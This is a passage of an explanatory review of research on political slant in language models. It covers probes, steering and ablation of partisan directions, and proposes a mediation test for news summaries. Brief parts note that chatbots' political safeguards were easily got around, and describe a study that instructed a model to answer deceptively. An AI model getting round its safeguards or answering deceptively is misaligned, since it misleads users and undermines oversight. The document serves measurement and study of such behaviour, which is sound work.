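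The reward models' political lean is a plausible source of slant in news tasks, but Fulay and colleagues did not test this. Their study scored isolated opinions, not summaries of articles or verdicts on claims. When a reward model compares two summaries of the same article, accuracy and clarity may matter far more than a small political preference. Developers can also train models in other ways, and current reward models may differ from the early ones in the study.

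### How much comes from the product around the model?

The company behind a chatbot usually adds a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may also add a search engine, a record of past conversations and filters that block some questions. Any of these can add or remove slant in what readers see without changing the model.

Where an instruction appears can matter as well as what it says. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy and colleagues sometimes put the political side in the user's request ("Write a Republican article") and sometimes in the system prompt ("You are a Republican journalist"). Most models showed a weaker preference for one side's articles when the instruction was in the system prompt, though Mistral's model was an exception on political topics.

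Safeguards can also prevent a questionnaire from detecting a chatbot's lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots political quizzes. Most had safeguards meant to keep them out of politics, but these were easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A chatbot's refusal to take a quiz is therefore weak evidence of how it will summarise an article, because the safeguards may not cover summaries.

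Both the Washington Post and the Swedish researchers tested the models through APIs, which normally bypass the chatbot's system prompt. So GPT's different results in the two tests are unlikely to come from ChatGPT's system prompt, and Grok's position on migration and gender probably comes from the model itself. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, links Grok's position to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to reflect his views.

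A questionnaire given to the model underlying Edge could not explain why the browser softens right-leaning articles more often, because the cause may be an instruction that Microsoft added to the finished product.

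## Is political slant represented inside language models?

In small open models, researchers can often tell from the numbers inside the model whether a text comes from the left or the right. The signal is usually clear from about the middle layers onward, and changing those numbers often changes the politics of what the model writes. But the numbers also reflect party style, text format and what the model has learned about famous names, so a "partisan" score based on them does not directly measure slant. Most of these studies use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies do not release the models themselves.

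### How researchers read and change hidden states

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through *layers*. Each layer updates every list, partly through components called *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state of the last token in a tweet can reflect the whole tweet because it contains information from all the tokens before it.

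A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as party, from hidden states. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the hidden states and find the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe's score for a hidden state h is a weighted sum of its numbers:

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If a probe is trained to give Republican texts high scores, a positive score means it classifies the text as Republican. The probe's weights define a direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the score. A probe's *AUC* is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen Republican text above a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

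A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the hidden states while the model writes. If u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, *steering* adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αu

*Ablation* removes the direction by subtracting the hidden state's projection on it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and u = (0.6, 0.8). Without b, the score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = −2 changes h to (1.8, −0.6), which scores 0.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h, leaving (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0.

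### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for such a direction in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a separate probe at every layer, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, labelled with the member's party.

| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onward | 0.92–0.945 |

Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the signal was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the generated text. The probe's AUC there was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of its training, which is the fairer figure. Even 0.935 may be slightly high, because Tam does not say whether each split kept all of a politician's tweets in either the training set or the test set. If some splits did not, the probe could have scored well partly by recognising individual politicians'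 habits.

A simpler direction, from the average Democratic hidden state to the average Republican one, had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam interprets the gap between this and the probe's AUC as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, so the gap shows only that the difference of means separates the parties less well.

Suppose one number in the hidden state rises both when a tweet is Republican and when it is about the economy, while a second number rises only when it is about the economy. If both parties tweet about the economy equally often, their averages differ only in the first number. The difference of means therefore uses only that number, so the topic adds noise to the score. A probe can remove this noise by subtracting the second number from the first, which leaves only party. But adding the probe's direction to steer the model also lowers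 the second number, which may change the topic, so a direction that reads party well may steer it poorly.

### Why could the model name the party only 64.4% of the time?

When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The gap between this and the probe's result is smaller than the probe's AUC suggests, because AUC doesn't measure the share of tweets classified correctly. The average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores form a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly.

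Tam attributes part of the gap to tweets with no political content, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", but such tweets cannot explain all of it. If the model classified every political tweet correctly and the rest at chance, an accuracy of 64.4% would mean that 71% of tweets had no political signal. In about half of all Republican–Democratic pairs, neither tweet would then have a signal. The probe could rank those pairs only at chance, so its AUC could not exceed about 0.75.

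The hidden states therefore contain information about party that the model's answers did not use. The gap between the probes' performance and the model's could have causes other than concealment. Each probe was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. The probe may also rely on clues that the model does not connect with party. And a model that answers "Democrat" too often would get many parties wrong even if it could rank the tweets well. Tam suggests that the model uses the signal in its framing, tone and choice of sources, but the gap is not evidence for this.

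### What happened when Tam changed the direction?

Tam tested the interventions on 150 prompts on contested issues, with pushes equal to 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length. These are the five published political examples:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | insure everyone, more fairly and effectively | be "a nightmare for taxpayers", says a Republican congressman | be a step back for patient care |
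| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | benefit workers, says the Economic Policy Institute | cost families $1,200 a year, says the Cato Institute | help low-paid workers but may cost jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless", says a former Democratic Senate leader | raise costs for the sick; medical groups oppose it | cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy, says Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump", though constitutional | a disaster for democracy |
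| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing, as a champion of the working class | "the radical left" | Vermont in the Senate |

Tam found that steering changed the model's completions in three ways. Sometimes the stance reversed, as with Medicare for All (a proposal for public health insurance for everyone) and the minimum wage. Sometimes the style and the type of authority changed. Both completions about Obamacare oppose repeal, but one quotes a politician and the other cites medical groups. The model also invented quotations from real politicians and commentators, mostly from the side Tam was steering towards. Tam could not trace these quotations to anything the speakers had said.

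The model's answers to some prompts with no obvious political content also changed. When Tam asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed to the right. Tam saw no such effect on advice about cars or home energy.

Steering did not always change the text in the expected way. Adding judges to the Supreme Court is mainly a Democratic proposal, yet steering left produced an attack on it and steering right produced a partial defence. Tam acknowledges in a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), that steering sometimes moved the text the opposite way. Tam does not report how many of the 150 prompts showed each kind of change, and did not have people or a scoring model rate the texts. The study is good evidence that the direction can affect political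 writing, but it does not show how reliably.

### Why did ablation leave a lean?

Removing the direction produced a neutral description of Sanders and a balanced answer on the minimum wage, but other completions still took a side. Tam suggests three explanations, which could all be true:

- The model may lean left because of its training text or the people who rated its answers. If this lean is spread throughout the model, removing one direction will not remove it.
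- Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which ablation removes only one.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from other information.

A general left-wing lean cannot explain the right-leaning answer on Medicare for All. A score of zero may also not be neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, the average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, but the model's average score on 84 varied prompts was 0.169. If all these scores share one scale, setting a typical prompt's score to zero moves it left by about the gap between the two parties' average tweets.

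The published examples also omit the unmodified model's answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, the unmodified model neutrally described Medicare for All as a proposed reform that would provide universal coverage. Ablation may therefore have made this answer more partisan, although the two papers may have used different prompt formats.

### Did Tam test random directions?

Neither paper reports steering along random directions, a control that matters because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the model's writing. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, includes this control by adding random vectors of the same length on the same schedule. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) averages the results of three random directions so that no single unusual direction determines the outcome.

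Steering a model with random vectors can work nearly as well as steering it with real ones. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), a model scored 65.87 on a set of maths problems when researchers steered it with vectors for the right language, and 62.43 when they used random vectors of the same length. Without the second score, a researcher might credit all of the first to the language vectors.

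In Tam's case, a random direction would barely affect the partisan score, because in 4,096 dimensions its typical overlap with any given direction is only about 1/64. If random pushes also made the model invent quotations, the inventions would be a side effect of disturbing it. Ablation already gives some reason to suspect this, since it produced a made-up newspaper byline in the answer about the Supreme Court. The stance reversals are harder to explain this way, because disturbing the model would not obviously make it praise Medicare for All when pushed one way and condemn it when pushed the other.

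### Does a high partisan score mean a slanted text?

A text can score as Republican without being slanted to the right. In *The Neutral Mask*, all 84 prompts received balanced answers, although nearly all scored on the Republican side.

To find out why, Tam used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary (here 64 out of 32,768). Some features were clearly partisan. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and Republicans wrote all 30 tweets that activated it most. But the feature that contributed most to the scores of ordinary prompts responded to numbered lists, statistics and a formal style. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets counted for this feature, so the probe scores this format as slightly Republican.

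This feature accounts for only about 0.03 of the average score of 0.169. Tam attributes another 0.114 to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. But that average must lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so it cannot be 0.114. The source of most of the offset remains unclear.

Tam also compared the instruction-trained model with its base model, the version before that training. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, compared with −0.01 to 0.39 for the trained model, and its text often favored one side. For example, it completed "The ACLU fights for" in the civil liberties group's own voice. When Tam steered with single features, the base model's text became partisan while the trained model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that instruction training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the model's writing.

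The disconnection cannot be complete, because steering along the whole direction changed the trained model's text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The narrower range may also have a simpler cause, the prompt format. If Tam put the trained model's prompts in chat format, each would end with the same marker, and hidden states read at that marker would resemble one another.

The strongest push along the whole direction in these tests also changed the score by 12, about 72 times the gap between the two parties' average tweets. A model's response to such a large push is weak evidence of how differences that arise in normal use affect it.

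### Lawmakers, news outlets and what a name reveals

An earlier study, *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025), found political directions using lawmakers' names instead of tweets. The researchers prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers, and recorded the output of every attention head before the model wrote anything. They then trained a probe on each head to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

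In each model, predictions from the best attention head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Non-linear probes did no better overall, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

Party alone accounts for most of the 0.85. If the parties are the same size and their scores do not overlap, a probe that identifies every lawmaker's party but ranks the members of each party at random will reach 0.75. The best head in Llama 2 reached 0.854, so its ranking of lawmakers within their parties must also have had a correlation of at least 0.4 with their actual order. This suggests that the model represents degrees of ideology as well as party.

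The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets. When Kim and colleagues prompted the models with the names of 400 outlets, the probes' scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media. The probes had not been trained on these ratings, so the direction is not specific to Congress. But the models could be recalling each outlet's reputation, so the result does not show that they can recognise slant in an unsigned article.

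Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis at Brown University, tested how much political information models retrieve from a name alone. The models only had to reverse the letters of each lawmaker's name, yet the best attention heads reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. Models evidently retrieve political information about well-known people even when the task doesn't require it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that politics affects the answer.

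Kim and colleagues also steered the models by adding each head's probe direction to its output, scaled to the normal spread of that output. They generated 1,134 statements on nine issues, using seven steering strengths from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-4o rated the statements, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people with mixed politics. Stronger conservative steering produced more conservative statements. When the researchers changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models.

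This is stronger evidence than a set of examples because it covers every steering strength and issue and includes ratings. But it also shows that steering has limits, since a correlation of 0.4 means that steering strength explains only about 16% of the variation in the ratings, and strengths above those tested made the text incoherent.

### Is there one political direction or several?

A single left-right direction may combine views that do not always go together. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for separate directions for four subjects: economics (equality versus markets), diplomacy (global versus national), civil rights (liberty versus authority) and society (progress versus tradition). They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and looked for the directions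 in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

They calculated each direction in three ways, using a probe, the difference of means, or the *first principal component*, which is the direction in which the differences between paired left and right statements vary most. The table shows how often each method correctly identified a new statement as left or right, averaged over the four subjects at the best layer.

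| Model | Probe | Difference of means | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 54% |
| Llama 3 3B | 95% | 74% | 53% |
| Gemma 1B | 92% | 64% | 50% |

The probe did best in every model, as it did in Tam's study. All three methods use a single direction, so political information can be present even when a simpler method barely detects it.

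Hu and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B mixes up left and right in its early layers. At layer 8, the directions for economic equality (left) and state authority (right) had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with −0.17 at layer 28. But these directions came from principal components, the least accurate method. At such an early layer, both components may mostly reflect something other than politics, such as sentence style.

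Tests on political statements that GPT-4o had not written provide better evidence for separate directions. A single left-right probe was less accurate on these statements, while the probes for separate subjects stayed accurate. The test was not fully independent, because some of the statements came from the 8values quiz, which had also supplied the definitions of left and right for the training statements.

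### Does a direction found in English work in other languages?

Directions found in English can shift a model's answers in other languages, but often with drawbacks. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 2,560 liberal and conservative English texts to find the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that best distinguished the two. They then steered 256 heads, a quarter of the total, along the difference between the mean activations for liberal and conservative texts. They used this direction instead of the probe's weights because earlier work on truthfulness had found it more effective for steering.

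The steered model took the Political Compass Test in five languages, with 11 versions of the prompt. In English, its answers moved towards the chosen side with every version. The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The table shows how many of the 62 statements, on average, received no valid answer at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
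|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Slovenian provides the clearest evidence that the direction carries over to other languages, because the steered model still gave valid answers to nearly every statement. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered it towards liberal answers in Turkish, more than half of its answers were invalid, so the political score is based on fewer than half of the statements.

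Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that political directions do not line up across languages. They rotated the hidden states for other languages to match the English ones before steering two 7-billion-parameter models. This reduced political lean more evenly across languages than using a separate direction for each. However, steering that only made the answers more random would also seem to reduce bias on their measure.

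These findings are compatible if the directions overlap only partly. Suppose the English and Turkish directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing a hidden state by 10 along the English direction then moves it by 5 along the Turkish one. The rest of the push, about 8.7, goes in directions unrelated to politics in Turkish. The push could therefore shift the answers and also make many of them invalid.

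Nourji tested whether a direction carries over to another political system, using English prompts about 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The best attention heads reached correlations of 0.42 to 0.67 with the members' left-right scores, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for the US Congress in the same years. The same heads tended to be the most informative for both legislatures. Nourji sees this as evidence of a partly shared structure for politics, but the two sets of prompts had nearly the same wording, which could also explain the overlap.

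### Which layers matter?

The studies broadly agree that political information is hard to read in the earliest layers and much clearer from the middle onward.

| Study | What the probes read | Where they worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Tam | Whole hidden state | Layer 14 of 32 onward |
| Kim and colleagues | Attention heads | Mostly layers 10 to 20 of 32 |
| Hu and colleagues | Whole hidden state | Middle layers onward |
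| Gurgurov and colleagues | Attention heads | Layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 of 32 |

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) fits this pattern. Models told to take a liberal or conservative perspective formed representations matching that perspective after the halfway point.

Some of the differences in the table come from what the researchers measured. An attention head's output is one contribution to the hidden state, which accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers. A few heads in the middle layers can therefore add political information that stays readable in the hidden state through the last layer. The studies may not all have found the same direction, even when they used the same model, because they used different texts and read different parts of the model.

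The layers where a probe detects political slant most accurately are not always the best layers for changing it. Kim and colleagues found that steering worked in the early and middle layers but had almost no effect from the middle to the end. Hu and colleagues also found that changes to the middle layers worked best.

A model's last layers can undo the effect of steering. Hu and colleagues asked a model about raising taxes on the rich while steering it to the right, and converted the hidden state at each layer into the words it made most likely. Words expressing a negative view ranked highest in the later layers, but "subject" replaced them in the last two, which suggests the model was about to call the question subjective. A political direction can therefore be easy to detect and steer without determining the final text, so researchers need to test separately whether it affects a news summary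 or a fact-check.

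## Do internal representations cause the slant seen in news tasks?

Internal representations may cause the slant, but no study seems to have shown this yet. Researchers have altered the output of summarising and fact-checking models by changing their hidden states. But the summarising study did not measure political slant, and the most detailed fact-checking study traced a bias about people's jobs, not their party.

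### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model summarises two articles about the minimum wage. One calls the rise "long-overdue" and the other calls it "job-killing", and the model drops only the second phrase. Researchers then find a partisan direction in its hidden states. It is tempting to conclude that political bias explains the difference, but that conclusion combines three claims:

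- The model registers that a text is partisan, so its hidden states differ between the two articles in a way that tracks politics.
- The model uses this information, so the summary would be different if the hidden states did not contain it.
- The model has a lean of its own, so it uses the information to favour one side even when nobody asks it to.

A successful probe supports only the first claim. Recognising partisan language is necessary for reading news well, and especially for editing it fairly. The second claim does not imply the third, because a model could use the information to be fair, for example by attributing "job-killing" to the columnist who wrote it.

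### What a probe can show

Even the first claim needs a control. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them about subjects that China censors, such as Tiananmen Square. In all nine models, the probes classified every prompt correctly. But in the models where Frank ran the comparison, probes separated prompts about food from prompts about technology just as well, and in one model they also separated two random groups of prompts. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and only 48 prompts, some direction will fit almost any labels.

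The probes' accuracy was informative only on prompts left out of the training. When Frank tested them on such prompts, the accuracy of probes trained on random labels fell to about 50%, while those trained on the real labels were right 73% to 100% of the time. The partisan probes of Tam and of Kim and colleagues passed similar checks, so those models represent partisanship internally.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that a model's later layers may never use the information a probe can read. When Frank asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, the probes worked perfectly on all four, but one model produced propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one avoided the question.

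Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe can read from a model's hidden states with what the model uses to give true-or-false verdicts. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely they matched the direction of a truth probe and then by how much a small change in each would shift the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

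Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. A partisan probe could also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. The numbered-list feature that Tam found, for example, raises the Republican score but may have nothing to do with how the model treats Republicans.

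A probe can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain objects' hidden states changed the model's answer, even though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily decoded the count from the same objects' hidden states, but replacing those states no longer changed the answer.

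### Why steering does not establish the cause

Tam concludes that the partisan direction "directly shapes generation" because steering changed the politics of what the model wrote. This does not by itself show that the direction produces the slant of ordinary output, which may have another cause. To show that the direction is responsible, researchers would have to hold it constant and see whether the slant shrinks. Tam's ablations come closest to this test, but several of the resulting texts still took a side.

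Adding a steering vector also moves the hidden state along every other direction that overlaps with it, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. If the partisan direction overlaps with one for anger, steering could make a text angrier, and readers might mistake the anger for a change in political slant.

Steering is also unreliable from one input to the next. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two models that are now old. For several sets, the vector pushed nearly half of the answers the wrong way. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "Yes" or option B, although the researchers had balanced the training examples to prevent this.

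Later work suggests why the same push can have very different effects. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the prompt as evidence about how to behave and steering as a change in the starting odds. The two add up on the scale of log odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = starting odds (log) + evidence from the prompt + steering

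Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour. If the other terms sum to −1, its probability rises from 27% to 73%. If they sum to −5, it rises only from 0.7% to 4.7%. Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on personality traits, such as psychopathy, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

If politics works the same way, steering results from short prompts may not carry over to news tasks. A prompt such as "Medicare for All would" gives the model little evidence about what to write next, so steering can easily reverse the answer. A full article gives it much more evidence, so the same steering might hardly change the summary.

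*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that directions taken from hidden states just before a model produces a behaviour steer it well, while those taken after the text has appeared are much weaker. Tam's direction comes from finished tweets. The direction that best detects a partisan article may therefore differ from the one that influences the model as it starts its summary.

### Experiments during summarising and fact-checking

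Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models in *Beyond Multiple Choice* while the models summarised conversations, scientific papers, and CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They found a direction for tone by comparing hidden states for 100 pairs of positive and negative texts. The table shows the average tone of the smallest Llama model's news summaries, where higher numbers are more positive.

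| Condition | Average tone |
|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Prompt asking for a positive tone, no steering | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 |

At steering strengths above 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the tone. These results make it plausible that steering could also slant a news summary politically, but Braun and colleagues did not test that, or whether the direction for tone explains the tone of ordinary summaries.

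*From Leniency to Suspicion* examines a model's hidden states during fact-checking. The researchers gave the open model OLMo-2 32B claims that PolitiFact had rated, each with a profile of the person who posted it. They changed only the person's job, for example from accountant to line cook. The model was slightly more likely to accept claims from people with lower-status jobs before post-training and slightly more likely to reject them afterward. Both gaps were smaller than one percentage point.

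Probes identified the type of job almost perfectly both before and after training, so training had not made jobs noticeably easier to detect in the hidden states. Probes identified the poster's star sign just as well, but shifting the hidden states along the star-sign direction affected the verdict no more than shifting them in a random direction. The model therefore encoded the star sign but did not use it to reach the verdict.

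To test whether the model used the job, the researchers calculated the average difference between its hidden states for lower-status and higher-status jobs. They then steered the model along this difference on other prompts and compared the effect with steering in random directions. Steering by the full size of the difference reproduced 106% of the gap before training and 84% after it. This is much better evidence than steering at an arbitrary strength, because it matches the size of the change that a real job title causes. The researchers also fixed their predictions before repeating the test on 400 new claims, and the results matched them.

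However, the close match is less surprising than it looks. The researchers measured the average difference in the later layers, just before the model answered. By then, it includes everything the job has changed, including any shift towards answering "false", so adding it should reproduce much of the gap however the job influenced the answer. The researchers did not remove the direction, but they suggest doing so as the next test.

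The study also tested party labels, but only their effect on verdicts. It used 552 politically neutral claims, with profiles that read "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or neither. In two 70-billion-parameter models, post-training shifted verdicts against Republicans relative to Democrats, by roughly 1 percentage point in Llama 3.1 and 2.5 in Tülu 3 for claims on which the model was close to undecided. It shifted OLMo-2's verdicts about 1 point the other way. These figures measure the change from post-training, not the final gap between the parties. The researchers treat them as secondary because the comparison is confounded.

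In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found directions that predict lawmakers' voting scores, as Kim and colleagues had. Zhang then steered a model along them to see whether this changed how it handled other political tasks. Like other steering experiments, this tests whether a direction can influence a task, not whether it causes the unmodified model's slant.

### Explanations that need no political representation

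A model could treat left and right articles differently without representing politics at all. Suppose it softens right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, as Edge does. Each possible explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The model tones down loaded words | The gap disappears when articles on both sides are equally heated |
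| Praise is easier to drop than criticism | The same pattern appears in articles about people outside politics, such as football managers |
| The model reacts to the outlet's name | The gap disappears without the name and reverses when the names are swapped |
| The product's instructions cause it | The gap disappears when the same model runs without them |

There is some evidence for the first two explanations. Judgmental words affected verdicts in *PolBiX*, and *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) lists emotionally arousing words, document length and document position as possible sources of bias when models summarise political texts. Xia and colleagues favour the second explanation for part of their results, but they could not separate the effect of a browser's instructions from that of its model. Outlet names had little effect on summaries in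 Park and Kim's experiment.

Political representations could still play a role under these explanations. An outlet's name could change the partisan projection, which then changes the summary. An instruction to "stay neutral" could work by making the model react to that projection. Hiding the name or removing the instruction would make the gap disappear whether or not the projection is involved, so these tests can show what triggers the slant but not which internal process produces it.

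### How to test the route

The test requires an open model that clearly slants a news task. For article writing, one candidate is the DeepSeek model in Yoo and Shin's study, which favoured left-wing minorities far more than right-wing ones. For summaries, researchers would first have to find an open model that softens one side more than the other. The test could then go as follows:

1. Write sets of three articles with the same facts: one slanted left, one slanted right to the same degree, and one neutral. Have readers from both parties check that the slants are equally strong, and leave out the outlet's name.
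2. Find the partisan direction using different articles, with the same summary instructions as in the test. Check that the probe works on topics it was not trained on and fails with shuffled labels.
3. Have the unmodified model summarise all the articles. Record the projection on the partisan direction, h · u, just before the first word of each summary. Later readings would partly reflect the slant of the words already written.
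4. Score the slant of each summary, and check whether articles with larger projections are also the ones whose slant the model changes most.
5. Repeat the summaries while holding the projection at a fixed value, such as the one from the neutral article or from the article on the other side.
6. Repeat step 5 with random directions, changing the hidden states by the same amount. Check that the summaries remain accurate and that the partisan signal does not return in later layers.

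To hold the projection at a value s, researchers can replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h + (s − h · u)u

where u is the partisan direction scaled to length 1. Ablation is the special case s = 0, but zero is not necessarily neutral, so the value from the matched neutral article is a better choice. Exchanging the values of two matched inputs is also possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) both removed and exchanged projections in this way, for pairs of questions that asked whether one thing causes another or the reverse.

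### Splitting the effect

If swapping the projections changes the gap between left and right, at least part of the gap passes through the partisan direction. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of it does. An earlier paper, which *Lagged Coupling* (2026) cites, used this method to study gender bias in language models.

Let S(article, projection) be the average number of points by which summaries weaken an article's slant. R and L are the right and left articles, and r and l are the projections that the model normally has when it summarises them. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

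- total effect: S(R, r) − S(L, l)
- part through the direction: S(R, r) − S(R, l)
- part by other routes: S(R, l) − S(L, l)

Suppose the model normally weakens right-leaning articles by 0.50 points and left-leaning ones by 0.30, a total effect of 0.20 points. With the projection held at the left-leaning value, it weakens right-leaning articles by 0.35. Then 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 points of the effect pass through the partisan direction, and 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 do not. If the model instead weakened right-leaning articles by 0.49 with the projection held, only 0.01 points would pass through the direction, and loaded words or something else would have to explain the other 0.19.

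The split can depend on which articles the researchers start from. Suppose they give left-leaning articles the right-leaning projection, and the model then weakens them by 0.40 points. The part through the direction is now 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points rather than 0.15. The two figures differ when changing the projection affects the model's output more for some articles than for others, so researchers should report both.

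The random directions from step 6 give a baseline. If an equally large random change also lowered the softening of right-leaning articles, from 0.50 to 0.45, then a third of the 0.15-point drop could come from disturbing the model rather than from politics.

A small effect through one direction would not rule out a political cause, because the rest of the effect could pass through other political directions. Hu and colleagues, for example, found separate directions for economic and social issues. Researchers could hold several directions fixed at once, but fixing more of them increases the risk of removing information the model needs to summarise the article.

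### Would it be the model's own lean?

A large effect through the partisan direction would support the second claim, that the model uses its internal representation of politics. The third claim, that the lean is the model's own, also depends on the instructions, because one sentence in them can change how a model relates politics to other ideas.

*Persona Perspectives* measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative scale and a good–bad scale inside Llama 3.1 8B. Without a system prompt, the two scales had a correlation of only 0.02. When the system prompt was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", more liberal words tended to fall closer to the good end (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative version more conservative words did (0.79). The seven other models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

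Those word scales suggest that the model has no lean by default, but another test in the same study suggests that it leans left. The researchers trained probes to recognise true statements on uncontroversial subjects and applied them to disputed political claims. Without a system prompt, one probe gave the typical liberal-endorsed claim an 86% chance of being true. With the conservative instruction, that figure fell well below 50%.

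Some of the disputed claims concern climate change or fraud in the 2020 election, where the evidence strongly favours one side, so a high rating for the liberal claims is not necessarily bias. Similar probes for morality also rated nearly all liberal positions on issues such as abortion and gun ownership as acceptable. Evidence cannot settle those issues, so these ratings are a better sign of a political lean. But they measure how the model represents isolated statements, not how it summarises an article that makes them.

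To test the third claim, researchers would have to repeat the mediation experiment with several neutral system prompts and train new probes for each, since an instruction can change what a direction represents. If right-leaning articles lost more of their slant under every prompt, and the partisan direction mediated the effect each time, the lean would come from the model itself. An effect that appeared only with one company's instructions would mean the lean was specific to that company's product.

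## Do slanted summaries and fact-checks change what readers believe?

In experiments, a single slanted summary moved readers' opinions a little towards its slant. A chatbot's verdict on a headline had a much larger effect on how much readers trusted the headline, even when the verdict was wrong. But most of these experiments used texts that researchers had deliberately slanted, probably far more strongly than browsers slant the news. None tested political news summaries from a real product.

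### From a slanted text to a changed belief

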